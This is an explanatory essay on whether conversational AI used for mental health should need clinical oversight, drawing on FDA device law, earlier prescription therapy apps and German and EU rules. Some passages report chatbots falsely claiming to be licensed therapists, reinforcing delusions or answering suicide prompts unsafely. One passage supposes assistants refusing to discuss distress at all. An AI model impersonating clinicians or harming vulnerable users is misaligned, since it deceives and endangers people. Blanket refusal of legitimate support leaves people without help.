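# Should some uses of conversational AI require clinical oversight, as prescription treatments do?

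## What it would mean to put a chatbot behind a prescription

Conversational AI is software that holds open-ended conversations with people in text or speech. Most of it now runs on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to produce fluent replies. Many people use it to cope with psychological distress, usually with no clinician involved. Some older software treatments for psychiatric conditions are available only on a clinician's order, as prescription drugs are. Legislators, regulators and companies now have to decide whether a similar rule should apply to some uses of chatbots, or to some of their users. That rule could be any clinical gate, meaning a requirement that makes use depend on a health professional's assessment, approval or supervision. A prescription is the most familiar kind.

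People in distress use four sorts of product. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, answers whatever the user types. A companion chatbot offers an ongoing friendly, emotional or romantic relationship. A wellness app promises help with things like stress or sleep but does not claim to treat a disease. One example is Ash, Slingshot AI's generative AI app for people with stress or relationship problems. The fourth sort is sold to treat a disorder. One example is Rejoyn, which is not a generative chatbot. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it for symptoms of major depression in adults aged 22 and over who take antidepressants and are under a clinician's care.

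A user could type the same despairing sentence into any of these except Rejoyn, which does not hold open conversations. Using any chatbot to cope with or treat distress is therapy-like use, whatever its maker intended, but US law mostly goes by the maker's intent.

### The legal test

A company that sells a medical device must normally supply "adequate directions for use", which the federal regulation *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* defines as directions that let a layperson use the device safely and for its purpose. Nobody can write such directions for a device that is safe to use only under the supervision of a practitioner with the relevant licence. *Prescription devices* (2024), section 801.109 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers these devices. A device may need supervision because of its potential for harm, the way people have to use it, or the "collateral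 measures" it needs, meaning whatever else has to happen around the treatment. The maker may then leave out the lay directions if it sells the device only on a practitioner's order and gives practitioners the information they need to use it safely.

A device requires a prescription if people cannot learn to use it safely from a leaflet, even if it is neither powerful nor invasive. For a chatbot, the corresponding question is whether any on-screen instructions would let a distressed person use it safely alone. The collateral measures needed for safe use probably matter most here. A conversation about low mood may do no harm in itself, but the missing safeguard may be a person who acts when the user mentions suicide.

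An over-the-counter device is one whose maker has shown that people can use it safely and effectively without a prescriber, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), an FDA briefing paper for its outside advisers. Most of the digital mental health devices the agency had authorised by then were prescription-only. A maker that wanted to drop the prescription requirement from a cleared device would probably have to file a new submission, because directions written for a professional can differ greatly from those that work for a patient.

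None of this matters unless the software is a medical device, which depends on its intended use. The FDA defines intended use as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling, and can infer it from the maker's statements, the product's design, or how the product is distributed. Software for diagnosing or treating a disease is a device, while software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle, with no link to a disease, is not. Slides from the FDA (2025) show how similar the two can be. An app with daily motivational tips to reduce stress is not a device. An app that offers a coping "Skill of the Day" to patients with diagnosed anxiety is aimed at a condition, and the agency treats it as a low-risk device and chooses not to enforce the rules against it, which is called enforcement discretion.

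A prescription requirement therefore applies only to a product that is a medical device and is unsafe without supervision. A general assistant whose developer makes no medical claims will usually not count as a medical device, however many people use it in place of a therapist. This is open to some argument, because a product's design, as well as its advertising, counts as evidence of its developer's intent.

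### What the FDA has authorised

The FDA has authorised no generative AI product for a mental health condition. Michelle Tarver, who directs the agency's device centre, said so at a public meeting in November 2025, according to the minutes (FDA, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, 2025). By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI of some kind. Its public list has since grown to 1,614 entries. Moen checked the list on 29 September for the app maker veisund and found no generative AI for mental health on it (*Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, 2026).

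The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the FDA cautions on the list's own page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it is not comprehensive. The list also lags behind the agency's decisions. The newest decision in the September 2026 update dates from 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), so an autumn clearance could be missing. But no announcement of one had surfaced by early December 2026, and the agency was still working out its general approach. In August it published a discussion paper on how to regulate generative AI in all types of medical devices. Reuter reported in November that the paper had drawn hundreds of comments (*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026).

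The word "generative" matters in that statement. In its briefing paper, the FDA went further and said that no AI devices had been authorised for any mental health use. That is too broad, at least if autism counts as a mental health condition, because Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, found six AI aids for diagnosing autism on the agency's own list.

The FDA also now allows some unauthorised devices to reach patients. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes a scheme in which selected makers offer such devices while they collect data on how patients fare. The agency does not enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation, but expects the makers to apply for authorisation later. The scheme covers only devices used alongside treatment that a clinician supervises, and only care under one payment model of Medicare, the public insurance programme that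 mainly serves older Americans.

MedTech Dive reported that two of the first four participants work in mental health. SonderMind has a smartphone app for anxiety and depression, for use alongside therapy or medication. Limbic's Unpacked uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (a structured talking treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour) by telephone. Unpacked is the closest thing to an AI therapist that the regulator has knowingly allowed in the United States, and access to it is under clinical control.

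### Four jobs, and whether a chatbot has any use for them

*FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* (Watson, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons for making software prescription-only: the disease is serious, the device carries more risk, a trained clinician has to confirm the diagnosis, or someone has to monitor the response or compare the treatment with the alternatives. Pear Therapeutics, which made such products, funded the article and employed three of its four authors, so the list comes from people with a stake in prescription status. Still, it fits well with the labelling required for prescription devices, which includes indications, frequency and duration of use, and contraindications. Together, the list and the labelling requirements suggest four separate jobs: confirming a diagnosis, excluding people for whom the treatment is unsafe, setting dose and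 duration, and arranging follow-up.

Confirming a diagnosis makes sense for a product sold to treat one disorder. Every digital mental health device that the FDA had authorised by late 2025 was for a specific condition, such as insomnia, and a clinician can check that the patient has it. A general assistant is not sold to treat a specific condition, and many people who tell it about a bad week have no disorder to confirm. Even for treatment products, a single diagnosis can be too narrow. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, told the FDA that regulation has to allow for patients with several conditions at once and should not rigidly tie rules to a single diagnosis.

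Excluding people is the job that carries over best, and it comes with a vocabulary that medicine has already worked out. A contraindication is a condition or circumstance in which a treatment should not be used, because the expected harm exceeds the benefit. A warning describes a serious harm that the treatment can cause, including in people who may properly take it. A precaution is special care that the patient or clinician should take so that use stays safe. Ibuprofen, the common painkiller, has all three. Someone who has had an asthma attack or hives after taking aspirin should not take it, which is a contraindication. It can cause stomach bleeding, which is a warning. A person with high blood pressure may be able to take it but should have the pressure checked, which is a precaution. (Current US labels for prescription drugs put warnings and precautions in a single section, and in everyday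 speech people blur them too.)

Some mental health software already has contraindications. MedTech Dive reported that SonderMind's app has them for suicidality, manic episodes, psychosis and post-traumatic stress disorder. An aspirin allergy, which is a contraindication for ibuprofen, rarely comes and goes within a month, but a manic episode can begin weeks after a clinician has found nothing to worry about, so a single check at the start would miss it.

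A chatbot's dose is hard to define because time limits control exposure but do little to control content. Unpacked runs in scheduled 20-minute calls, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*, and any chatbot could have a daily time limit. But a 200 mg ibuprofen tablet contains the same thing in every packet, while generative products, in the FDA's description, produce "unbounded outputs" and rely on underlying models that change quickly. A clinician who prescribed a chatbot for eight weeks might find that the maker had altered it in week three. Duration is even harder to define for companion chatbots, because people keep them in order to continue the relationship, and it is not obvious what finishing the course would mean.

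Follow-up could be better with a chatbot than with a pill, because the conversations leave a transcript, while a pill leaves no record of what happened after the patient took it. According to Fierce Healthcare, Limbic's clinicians review session content and progress, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over from the AI. In the Therabot trial, Jacobson's team read every message. This reading takes clinicians' time, which is in short supply. It may also make the products less appealing, since the FDA lists a sense of privacy among the reasons people like them, and some users will say less if they know that a professional is reading.

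A legislator could require some of these functions and not others. Exclusion and follow-up would make sense for almost any chatbot that people use for therapy, including a general assistant. Diagnosis and a fixed course of treatment fit only a product designed to treat a condition.

### Prescribed, over the counter, or neither

The best-known version of the analogy comes from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*. Its unsigned background section says the oversight needed depends on whether a language model serves as therapy or as something more like a friend. If it is therapy, a licensed clinician would prescribe it, monitor whether it works and manage adverse events. Using it without a clinician would be like using an over-the-counter treatment, and regulators would oversee it as one, for instance by checking that the claims made for it are valid. The Academy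 adds that some chatbots are in effect already over-the-counter treatments, without formal approval or rigorous testing. If the chatbot is more like a friend, there may be much less need for oversight, though the Academy leaves open what to do about children and people with severe mental illness.

The first half of the comparison holds up well, and Unpacked is close to a working example. The second half gives the chatbots too much credit. The maker of an over-the-counter device has shown the FDA that people can use it safely without a prescriber, and no maker of a mental health chatbot has done that. A dietary supplement may be a closer match, because it goes on sale without proof that it works and the seller may not claim that it treats a disease. If today's chatbots were over-the-counter treatments, a prescription rule would take away a freedom that their makers had earned with evidence.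 But nobody has yet tested the evidence for either status.

The case for requiring clinical oversight follows from the idea of adequate directions. Instructions protect people who can tell that the instructions apply to them, and mania or a growing delusion can remove that ability. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the FDA that people who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed warnings, and that vulnerable users may move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. At the same meeting, two university researchers, Agnew and Ong, presented evidence that language models can reinforce delusions and respond unsafely to prompts about suicide. Even Jacobson, who has spent years building a mental health chatbot and reports good results from it, wrote for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that no generative AI is ready to work fully on its own in mental health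 care. If they are right, supervision is one of the collateral measures needed to use the treatment safely, and the law already has a category, prescription, for treatments that need it.

The case against requiring a prescription is that people who can't get one will still talk to chatbots. The rule would bind companies that declare a medical purpose and submit their products for review, while general assistants would stay open to everyone. It could therefore push people away from products tested on patients and towards untested ones. Jacobson wants human oversight, yet he warned the FDA against prescription-only approaches and pointed to the widespread unregulated use of general models. By the FDA's figures, 57.8 million American adults have a mental illness, and many of them don't get consistent treatment, so for a good number the realistic alternative to an unsupervised chatbot is no help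 at all. The legal scholar Hank Greely, also writing for the Academy, would put the burden of proof on those who promote the AI, but he would judge it by whether having a human in the loop makes care better or worse, and would drop the requirement if a chatbot alone did as well as one with a clinician.

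## What prescription status has done for earlier therapeutic software

In 2017 the FDA authorised reSET, a prescription-only app for people in treatment for drug problems. About ten related products have followed. The history of these products is the nearest thing to a test of how requiring a prescription affects therapeutic software, although they all use structured lessons or exercises rather than open-ended conversation.

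Only one of the products in the table below is available without a prescription. Scott (2025) listed most of them for the FDA's outside advisers in *FDA Perspective*.

| Product | Condition | Authorised | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| reSET | Substance use disorder | 2017 | Prescription |
| reSET-O | Opioid use disorder, alongside the medicine buprenorphine | 2018 | Prescription |
| Somryst | Chronic insomnia | 2020 | Prescription |
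| EndeavorRx | Inattention in children with ADHD | 2020 | Prescription |
| Rejoyn | Major depression | 2024 | Prescription |
| MamaLift Plus | Mild to moderate postpartum depression | 2024 | Prescription |
| EndeavorOTC | Inattention in adults with ADHD | 2024 | Over the counter |
| SleepioRx | Chronic insomnia | 2024 | Prescription |
| DaylightRx | Generalised anxiety disorder | 2024 | Prescription |
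| LumosityRx | Inattention in adults with ADHD | 2025 | Prescription |
| Motivista | Loss of motivation and pleasure in schizophrenia | 2026 | Prescription |

### Two device classes

Manufacturers bring most new devices to the US market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The first product of a type has no equivalent, so the FDA creates a class for it and attaches special controls, conditions that every later device in the class must also meet.

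The class the FDA created for reSET now covers all the products in the table except those for ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder). FindLaw's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders* (2025) gives its definition as "a prescription only device" that delivers a computerised version of behavioural therapy for a specific condition, as an addition to clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. Because the prescription is part of the definition, a company that wanted to sell a depression app without one could not simply cite Rejoyn as its precedent and would probably have to ask the FDA for a new class.

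The special controls require the maker to document and test the software, and to supply clinical data that describe a validated form of behavioural therapy and show that the software delivers it. The labelling must include illustrated instructions, a summary for physicians of the clinical testing, and warnings that the device is not a stand-alone therapy or a substitute for medication.

FDA created a separate device class for EndeavorRx, a video game for children with ADHD. The controls are similar, though the maker must also use a validated measure of effectiveness and record all adverse events. But FDA's *Classification of the Digital Therapy Device for Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* (2024) defines the class differently, as software that supplements "clinician supervised treatment", and does not mention a prescription. The agency restricted EndeavorRx to prescription use, but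 the class could also include a product without that restriction.

These controls address fairly modest risks. For the behavioural therapy class, the FDA identified ineffective treatment, software failure and improper use. For the ADHD class, it added risks such as frustration, headaches, seizures, screen addiction and poor sleep. Neither list includes harmful advice from the software, presumably because a reviewer could read the lessons in advance.

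### What the trials found

The FDA's decision summary for reSET, which Innolitics reproduces, describes a trial with 507 people in outpatient addiction treatment. For 12 weeks, about half had the usual therapy sessions, some four to six hours a week. The others had two hours less therapy each week and worked through reSET's lessons on a computer. In the last four weeks, 29.7% of the reSET group were abstinent, against 16.0% of the comparison group. The reSET group was also less likely to drop out of treatment (27.8% against 36.5%).

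reSET's authorised use leaves out people whose main drug is an opioid. Among the 399 participants who remained after that exclusion, the gap in abstinence was wider, at 40.3% against 17.6%.

It is hard to know how much of this the lessons achieved, because the reSET group could also earn prizes for completing lessons and passing drug tests, and the comparison group could not. The prizes were typically worth about $1, but a few were worth $80 to $100. Rewards for abstinence are an addiction treatment in their own right, and nobody had evaluated reSET without them. The trial also tested a desktop version, which most participants used mainly at their clinic, rather than the phone app that Pear Therapeutics later sold.

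EndeavorRx had a better control group but a less useful result. Its maker, Akili, tested it for four weeks in 348 children aged 8 to 12 with ADHD, according to the decision summary that Innolitics reproduces. EndeavorRx was given to 180 children, who steered by tilting a tablet and tapped targets while an algorithm adjusted the difficulty. The other 168 played a different game without that algorithm. The main outcome, a score on a computer test called the Test of Variables of Attention, rose by an average of 0.93 points with EndeavorRx and 0.03 with the other game, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006).

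But the groups showed no statistically significant difference on seven scales that parents or clinicians filled in. Akili may therefore claim only that children do better on a computer test, and the authorised wording includes a caution that behaviour such as hyperactivity may not improve. The trial gives parents little reason to expect help with homework or outbursts.

Rejoyn combines a memory exercise that uses pictures of emotional faces with short lessons in cognitive behavioural therapy and text messages. Otsuka, the drug company behind it, tested it in adults whose antidepressant had not helped enough. The published protocol, *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Digital Therapeutic (CT-152)*, and the clearance summary on the FDA's website both give the number of participants as 386. *Supporting the Primary Outcomes of the Mirai Trial* (Hudgens, Purnajo and colleagues, 2026) has the same number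 in a table, but says at one point that data came from 368 participants.

The trial randomised 386 people, 194 to Rejoyn and 192 to a sham app that had a memory exercise with shapes but no therapy lessons. Of these, 354 did at least one session and had a depression score from before treatment and at least one from after it began. The figure of 368 matches no group in the trial and looks like an error.

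Otsuka had specified the group of 354, rather than all 386 participants, for its primary analysis, and that analysis missed statistical significance. On a 60-point depression scale, scores fell by 9.03 points with Rejoyn and 7.25 with the sham. The gap of 1.78 points had a p-value of 0.0568, above the trial's threshold of 0.049. An analysis of all 386 people, with statistical estimates in place of missing scores, gave a gap of 2.12 points and a p-value of 0.0211. Otsuka's conference poster, *A Prescription Digital Therapeutic, CT-152, for Treating Major Depressive Disorder* (Rothman, Slomkowski and colleagues, 2025), presents this second analysis as supportive, not primary.

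The FDA cleared Rejoyn anyway. Patients' ratings and those of the trial's clinicians both favoured it, and the investigators attributed no adverse events to it. The missed threshold therefore doesn't show that Rejoyn fails to work, but the likely benefit is small. About 45% of the Rejoyn group improved by at least 10 points, against 35% of the sham group, and four weeks after treatment ended the average difference between the groups had shrunk to about one point.

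The most recent trial, of Motivista, gave a clearer result. Motivista is a 16-week course of lessons, goals and daily check-ins for adults with schizophrenia. It targets "negative" symptoms, such as loss of motivation and pleasure, rather than hallucinations or delusions. According to the FDA (2026), Click Therapeutics randomised 457 people who were stable on antipsychotic medication to Motivista or to a control app that required similar daily effort. Scores for loss of motivation and pleasure fell by 6.8 points with Motivista and 4.2 with the control, and this time the difference was statistically significant in the prespecified analysis (p = 0.0003).

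### What the prescriber added

None of these trials compared the same software with and without a prescriber, so they can't show directly what the prescription contributed, though the files contain some indirect evidence.

The most persuasive argument for prescription status is that a clinician can exclude patients whom the software may not suit. Among the 108 people in the reSET trial whose main drug was an opioid, 5.7% of those given reSET were abstinent at the end, against 15.9% of those in ordinary treatment. This was a small subgroup, one of several, so chance may explain the difference. If the difference was real, the cause could have been the software or the loss of two hours a week with staff. Either way, a clinician who knows a patient's history is better placed to make that exclusion than a patient downloading an app.

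Follow-up varied widely among prescription products. reSET prompts patients every four days to report drug use and cravings, and their answers appear on a clinician's dashboard next to drug-test results. Rejoyn has no such dashboard, does not monitor symptoms and cannot alert the prescriber, so if a patient deteriorated halfway through the course, the clinician would find out only at the next appointment or if the patient called. A prescription therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone monitors the patient, and a legislator who wants monitoring would have to require it separately.

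Supervision also made it easier to authorise a product on limited data. Motivista's trial included only four people aged 18 to 21. Click argued that results in older adults should apply to this group too, and that ordinary supervised care, safeguards in the app and advice on the label would manage young patients' extra risks, such as missed medication. The FDA cleared the app for everyone aged 18 and over. The clearance helps young people with schizophrenia, who have few treatments for these symptoms, but it relies on clinicians actually monitoring them.

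Motivista also shows that clinical oversight can let people use software that might otherwise be kept from them. Most people would probably consider schizophrenia a strong reason to keep someone away from an unsupervised chatbot. In the trial, one man using Motivista had two brief flare-ups of psychosis, the first of which took him to an emergency department. His doctors temporarily raised his antipsychotic dose, and he stayed on the app. The investigator thought the flare-ups were possibly related to Motivista because of their timing, while the company attributed them to the normal course of the illness. Because a clinician was already involved, the man could get help before anyone settled the cause.

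### How Akili dropped the prescription

Akili began selling EndeavorOTC, an adult version of its game, in June 2023, before it had FDA clearance for adults. MedTech Dive reported that the company relied on a pandemic policy that let companies offer low-risk mental health software without clearance. That September, Akili announced that it would leave the prescription business, and Healthcare Brew (2023) reported that it planned to seek over-the-counter status for the children's game as well. The FDA cleared EndeavorOTC in June 2024.

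The evidence for the change was thin. The file in Innolitics' *EndeavorOTC* shows that Akili rewrote the labelling and ran human-factors tests, which check whether the intended users can operate a product safely without help. Akili also ran a trial in 221 adults with ADHD, all of whom got the game. A third dropped out. Among the 153 in the main analysis, the attention score rose by 6.46 points over six weeks, about seven times the gain in the children's trial on essentially the same measure. The adult trial had no control group, so it can't show how much of that gain came from the game and how much from practice, expectation or the difference in age between the two trials. ADHD symptoms improved by 8.3 points on a standard scale, less than the 10 points that Akili treated as clinically meaningful in its submission.

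Akili answered that the children's trial had already shown an effect against a control game, and that scores on this attention test do not respond much to placebo. That is a reasonable argument that the game works, but it has little bearing on whether people need a clinician to use it well, because the researchers had confirmed every participant's diagnosis by interview.

An ordinary buyer gets no such interview, but the conditions for use have hardly changed. EndeavorOTC is for adults who have certain types of ADHD and "a demonstrated attention issue", and not for anyone with a second psychiatric condition. Few people could establish on their own that they meet these conditions. When Akili recruited for the children's trial, 482 of the 857 children it screened failed to qualify, mostly because they did not show a large enough attention problem on the computer test. Some buyers of EndeavorOTC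 probably don't have the attention problem it is meant to treat.

The FDA could tolerate this because the game poses little risk to people it doesn't suit. In the adult trial, 5% of participants had side effects from the game, mainly nausea and headaches, and none was serious. The switch therefore shows that a low-risk game didn't need a prescription once its maker had adapted the instructions, but not that buyers can judge whether the game is suitable for them.

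Access also does not seem to depend on the strength of the evidence. Lumos Labs, which makes the Lumosity brain-training games, obtained clearance in 2025 for an attention program for adults with ADHD after a trial in 560 people, according to pharmaphorum's *Scoop*. The program, LumosityRx, is nonetheless a prescription product (Halsey, 2025, *FDA Clears Prescription Digital Therapeutic LumosityRx for Adults with ADHD*). Two companies therefore sell adults software for much the same problem, one through doctors and the other through an app store. This probably reflects what each company applied for more than any difference in risk.

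### From a prescription to a payment

Akili's reasons for leaving were commercial. Its chief executive, Eddie Martucci, said the move would remove barriers for patients and reduce the company's reliance on intermediaries and insurers, according to pharmaphorum's *Akili exits the prescription DTx market, slashing staff*. In 2022 the company had revenue of $323,000, mostly from prescriptions for EndeavorRx. In its first three months, EndeavorOTC attracted just over 4,000 subscribers who brought in an average of $81.88 each, BioPharma Dive reported. That comes to about $330,000, slightly more than the company's revenue for all of 2022.

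The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the over-the-counter model, because EndeavorOTC had a new and larger group of possible customers as well as an easier way to reach them. Its revenue was also tiny compared with the company's costs. Fierce Biotech (2023) reported that Akili expected to spend between $42 million and $47 million in 2024, even after the savings from giving up prescriptions. Four quarters of revenue at the first quarter's level would have covered about 3% of that.

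Pear's trouble came mostly after clinicians had written prescriptions for its software. The company earned nothing from a prescription until the patient had filled it and an insurer had agreed to pay. By Pear's own account, clinicians wrote more than 45,000 prescriptions for its three products in 2022. Patients filled only a little over half of them, and insurers paid for fewer than half of those filled, so roughly one prescription in four or five produced any revenue. The price of a course of reSET was more than $1,000.

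Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023 and sold its assets for a total of $6.05 million. Corey McCann, its founder and chief executive, blamed insurers. He wrote that they could still refuse to pay even though Pear had shown that clinicians would prescribe its products and patients would use them. McCann had an obvious interest in this explanation, and an insurer could reply that it had good reason to hesitate over a treatment whose main trial had combined the software with cash-like prizes. Still, the prescription figures fit McCann's account fairly well, since doctors were clearly willing to prescribe.

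FDA authorisation was not enough because insurers' written policies set further conditions. Premera (2026), an American health insurer, covers a prescription digital therapeutic only if the FDA has authorised it, credible scientific evidence supports it, and other conditions are met. AmeriHealth has similar terms and requires a prescription from a licensed healthcare provider. A company that keeps its product prescription-only therefore has to persuade doctors and then insurers. If it drops the prescription requirement, it gives up insurance money under policies like these, and patients have to pay for the product themselves.

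Medicare had no dedicated way to pay for such software while Pear was in business. When Big Health announced the clearance of SleepioRx in August 2024, it hoped a new Medicare fee schedule would change that, according to Medtech Insight's *Big Health Gets Good Night Sleep With FDA Approval*. In January 2025 Medicare introduced three billing codes for digital mental health treatment. One pays a clinician's practice for supplying the device and getting the patient started. The other two pay for the clinician's time managing the treatment each month, in 20-minute blocks. Medicare at first limited the codes to devices in reSET's class, then extended them to the ADHD class in 2026.

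Clinicians can use the codes to bill for the follow-up that Rejoyn's design leaves to them. But Medicare let its regional contractors price the supply of the device instead of setting a national price, so a practice may have to buy access for a patient without knowing how much it will be reimbursed.

Woebot was a chatbot that delivered cognitive behavioural therapy through replies its staff had written in advance. The company shut it down at the end of June 2025, before it reached the stage where a prescription or billing code could matter. Its founder, the psychologist Alison Darcy, told the health news outlet STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation. She added that AI was moving faster than the regulator, which had not yet worked out how to handle large language models. Woebot faced a long and costly review for its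 scripted product, while users could already talk to far more fluent general assistants that had been through no review.

### Germany's two routes

Germany has handled both access and payment differently. Since 2020, its public health insurers, which cover about nine in ten residents, have had to pay for any app on an official list of digital health applications. The list includes apps for depression, anxiety and insomnia as well as for physical conditions. Patients can get an app by prescription from a doctor or psychotherapist, or they can apply to their insurer without a prescription if they have proof of the diagnosis.

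The direct route separates diagnosis from the decision to use an app, which American prescriptions combine. Someone qualified must still have diagnosed the condition, but no clinician has to decide whether the app suits the patient now or monitor the patient's progress. That could make a real difference to patients whose own doctor is sceptical of apps or has no free appointments. Most users have still come with a prescription, perhaps because the visit that produces the diagnosis is also the easiest time to ask for the app.

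Guaranteed payment in Germany has led to far more use of therapeutic apps than American makers achieved. By the end of 2024, German insurers had spent more than €200 million on listed apps, according to their national association, which is unhappy with what it got for the money. A maker can join the list provisionally, before proving a benefit, and can set its own price for the first year. Germany therefore solved Pear's problem partly by having insurers pay before a benefit had been proved. Only about one app in five had proved a benefit when it joined. The insurers pay for the apps and want lower prices, so they are not neutral, but their complaint about evidence is fair.

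### Prescription, payment or weak effects

The record of Pear and Akili only partly supports the argument that prescription requirements make useful products fail. The requirement did make products harder to sell, because a company had to persuade doctors as well as patients, and some patients never filled their prescriptions. Akili's quick sales after June 2023 suggest that this difficulty was considerable, at least for adults willing to pay about $80.

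The larger losses had other causes. Pear got its prescriptions but couldn't get paid for most of them. Requiring insurers to pay, as Germany does, would have helped it without any change to the prescription rule. Pear's price made this worse, since an insurer has more reason to refuse a supplement to treatment at $1,000 than at $80. Weak effects were a separate problem. EndeavorRx produced no measurable change in parents' or clinicians' ratings, and Rejoyn's advantage over a sham was under two points on a 60-point scale. Selling them over the counter would not have made them work better. Woebot's founder blamed the cost of authorisation, which a company faces whether it applies for prescription or over-the-counter status.

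How much of this applies to chatbots is less certain, because the content of all these products was largely fixed before patients used them. A doctor who prescribes Rejoyn can find out what its 18 lessons contain. Motivista sends personalised messages and tries to build something like a working relationship with the patient, but within a planned sequence of 44 lessons and 17 goals. The experience with insurers, prices and doctors' willingness to prescribe probably applies to a conversational product meant to be sold as a treatment. The apps' safety record is a poor guide to the safety of a generative chatbot, because the chatbot's content is not fixed in advance.

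Scott of the FDA gave the agency's advisers examples of hazards from generative products that do not appear in either existing class, including a missed suicidal crisis, a physical illness that the software mistakes for a mental one, and wrong or invented therapeutic advice. The slide listed possible safeguards for the missed crisis, such as a plan for escalating the case and automatic detection of emergencies, but showed only a question mark for the other two hazards.

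## Deciding which chatbots and which conversations the rule covers

A rule that requires clinical oversight has to specify what it applies to. Legislators could use a claims test, based on what the maker claims about the product; a conduct test, based on what the software does in conversation; or a user test, based on the condition of the person using it. These tests often give different results for the same chatbot, and companies can avoid each one in a different way.

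### Going by the maker's claims

Under US law, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker claims it does. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle has been excluded since 2016. A company that wants to avoid device regulation therefore has good reason to present its chatbot as a general wellness product, meaning a low-risk product for healthy living. The FDA revised its guidance on these products on 6 January 2026.

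Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the agency does not intend to examine whether a product is a device if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk to users and other people. The guidance isn't binding, and a product can fall within it without anyone having shown that it is safe or that it works.

The FDA gives examples of wording on each side of the line:

| General wellness claim | Medical claim |
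|---|---|
| Promotes relaxation or manages stress | Helps treat an anxiety disorder |
| Boosts self-esteem | Treats an eating disorder, such as anorexia |
| Improves concentration or problem-solving | Diagnoses or treats autism |

A maker can even name a disorder, within limits. The FDA accepts software that records a person's sleep, work and exercise and that, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". The maker must use that phrase or "may help to reduce the risk of", and experts must generally accept that the lifestyle choice helps. So a company could probably advertise a chatbot as a way to unwind after work without falling under device law, but the same chatbot, with the same replies, would be a medical device if the company advertised it as a treatment for generalised anxiety disorder.

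The low-risk condition could in principle stop a company from relying on mild wording alone. A product fails the condition if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses technology that may endanger people without specific regulatory controls. The FDA's examples of such technology, lasers and radiation, are little help in judging a chatbot. But the agency also recommends considering whether it already regulates products of the same type, and it does regulate computerised behavioural therapy. A chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy under a wellness label is therefore open to challenge. It is hard to predict how the FDA would decide, since none of the guidance's nine worked examples is a chatbot.

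A law firm's note, Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), says the revision offers more to makers of wearables and sensors, though it is ambiguous even for them. The awkward passage for chatbots is a list of features that disqualify a product, whether they appear in its advertising, interface or functions. These include references to specific diseases and prompts that recommend specific clinical action. A chatbot that named depression and urged the user to see a doctor about it would fail on both counts. The list is part of a discussion of sensors, and the FDA probably did not mean to discourage chatbots from sending people to a doctor. Read literally, though, it gives a wellness company a reason to do less for a user who is getting worse.

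The claims test covers companies that openly sell treatment, and it is easy to apply because a regulator can read an advertisement before anyone has used the product. But it misses general assistants and most companion chatbots, and a company can avoid it by rewriting its advertising. It also tends to penalise more careful firms. A company that tests its chatbot on depressed patients and advertises the result has made a medical claim, while a competitor that has tested nothing can stay outside the rule by advertising only help with stress.

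Unlike earlier software, chatbots can also produce claims that their maker never wrote. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024, and his mother sued over his use of the companion service Character.AI. According to the bill analysis in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), she alleged that a chatbot on the service had falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. A test based only on advertising would miss such claims. California law already forbids both advertising and functions that imply that a licensed health professional is providing the AI's care or advice.

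The European Union and Britain also start from the maker's stated purpose. The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines that purpose by the label, instructions and promotional material, so a general assistant whose developer makes no medical claims will usually fall outside it, as in the United States. The two systems differ more in how they treat software with a medical purpose. EU rules put software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to assess it before sale. Britain's older rules have let the makers of much medical software certify it themselves. A depression chatbot could therefore face quite different scrutiny in Ireland and Great Britain, while ChatGPT would face no device review in either.

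### Going by what the software does

Stephen Gilbert, who studies medical device regulation at Dresden University of Technology, and his colleagues argue that regulators should classify language models by their function. Those that provide therapy-like functions should count as medical devices, they say, with clear safety standards and continuous monitoring, according to Healthcare in Europe's *AI chatbots for mental health*. Some chatbots already give therapy-like guidance, or even pose as licensed clinicians, without approval. The researchers don't think it is enough to tell users they are talking to an AI, as the EU's AI Act requires.

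The argument for a conduct test is strong as far as risk is concerned. A bad reply to a suicidal person does the same damage whether the company sells the chatbot as a treatment, a friend or a writing aid. The test would also end the odd situation in which the least-tested chatbots are the easiest to sell.

But a test based on what a chatbot can do would also cover general assistants. A capable assistant can usually make a fair attempt at helping someone work through a worry using the methods of cognitive behavioural therapy. If that is enough to make it a medical device, then every general assistant is one, even for the many people who use it only for spreadsheets and recipes. Device law fits such a product badly because it has no single condition to treat and its underlying model keeps changing. The cheapest way for a developer to comply would be to make the assistant refuse to talk about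 distress. That would protect some people from harmful replies but turn away others who have nobody else to talk to late at night.

Gilbert's team gives a partial answer by also recommending that language models keep to basic, non-medical information, avoid impersonating therapists, and direct people to professional help when they need it. Together, the proposals would let a developer either submit its product as a device or keep it out of therapy.

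Someone would still have to draw the line between information and therapy. Explaining what cognitive behavioural therapy is counts as information, but asking a user to write down a frightening thought, list the evidence against it and report back tomorrow is therapy. Much ordinary sympathetic conversation lies in between. A workable rule would probably need a threshold, such as the use of a structured technique on someone's symptoms over several sessions. A regulator could then check compliance by running test conversations, for which the Dresden researchers propose simple open-access tools.

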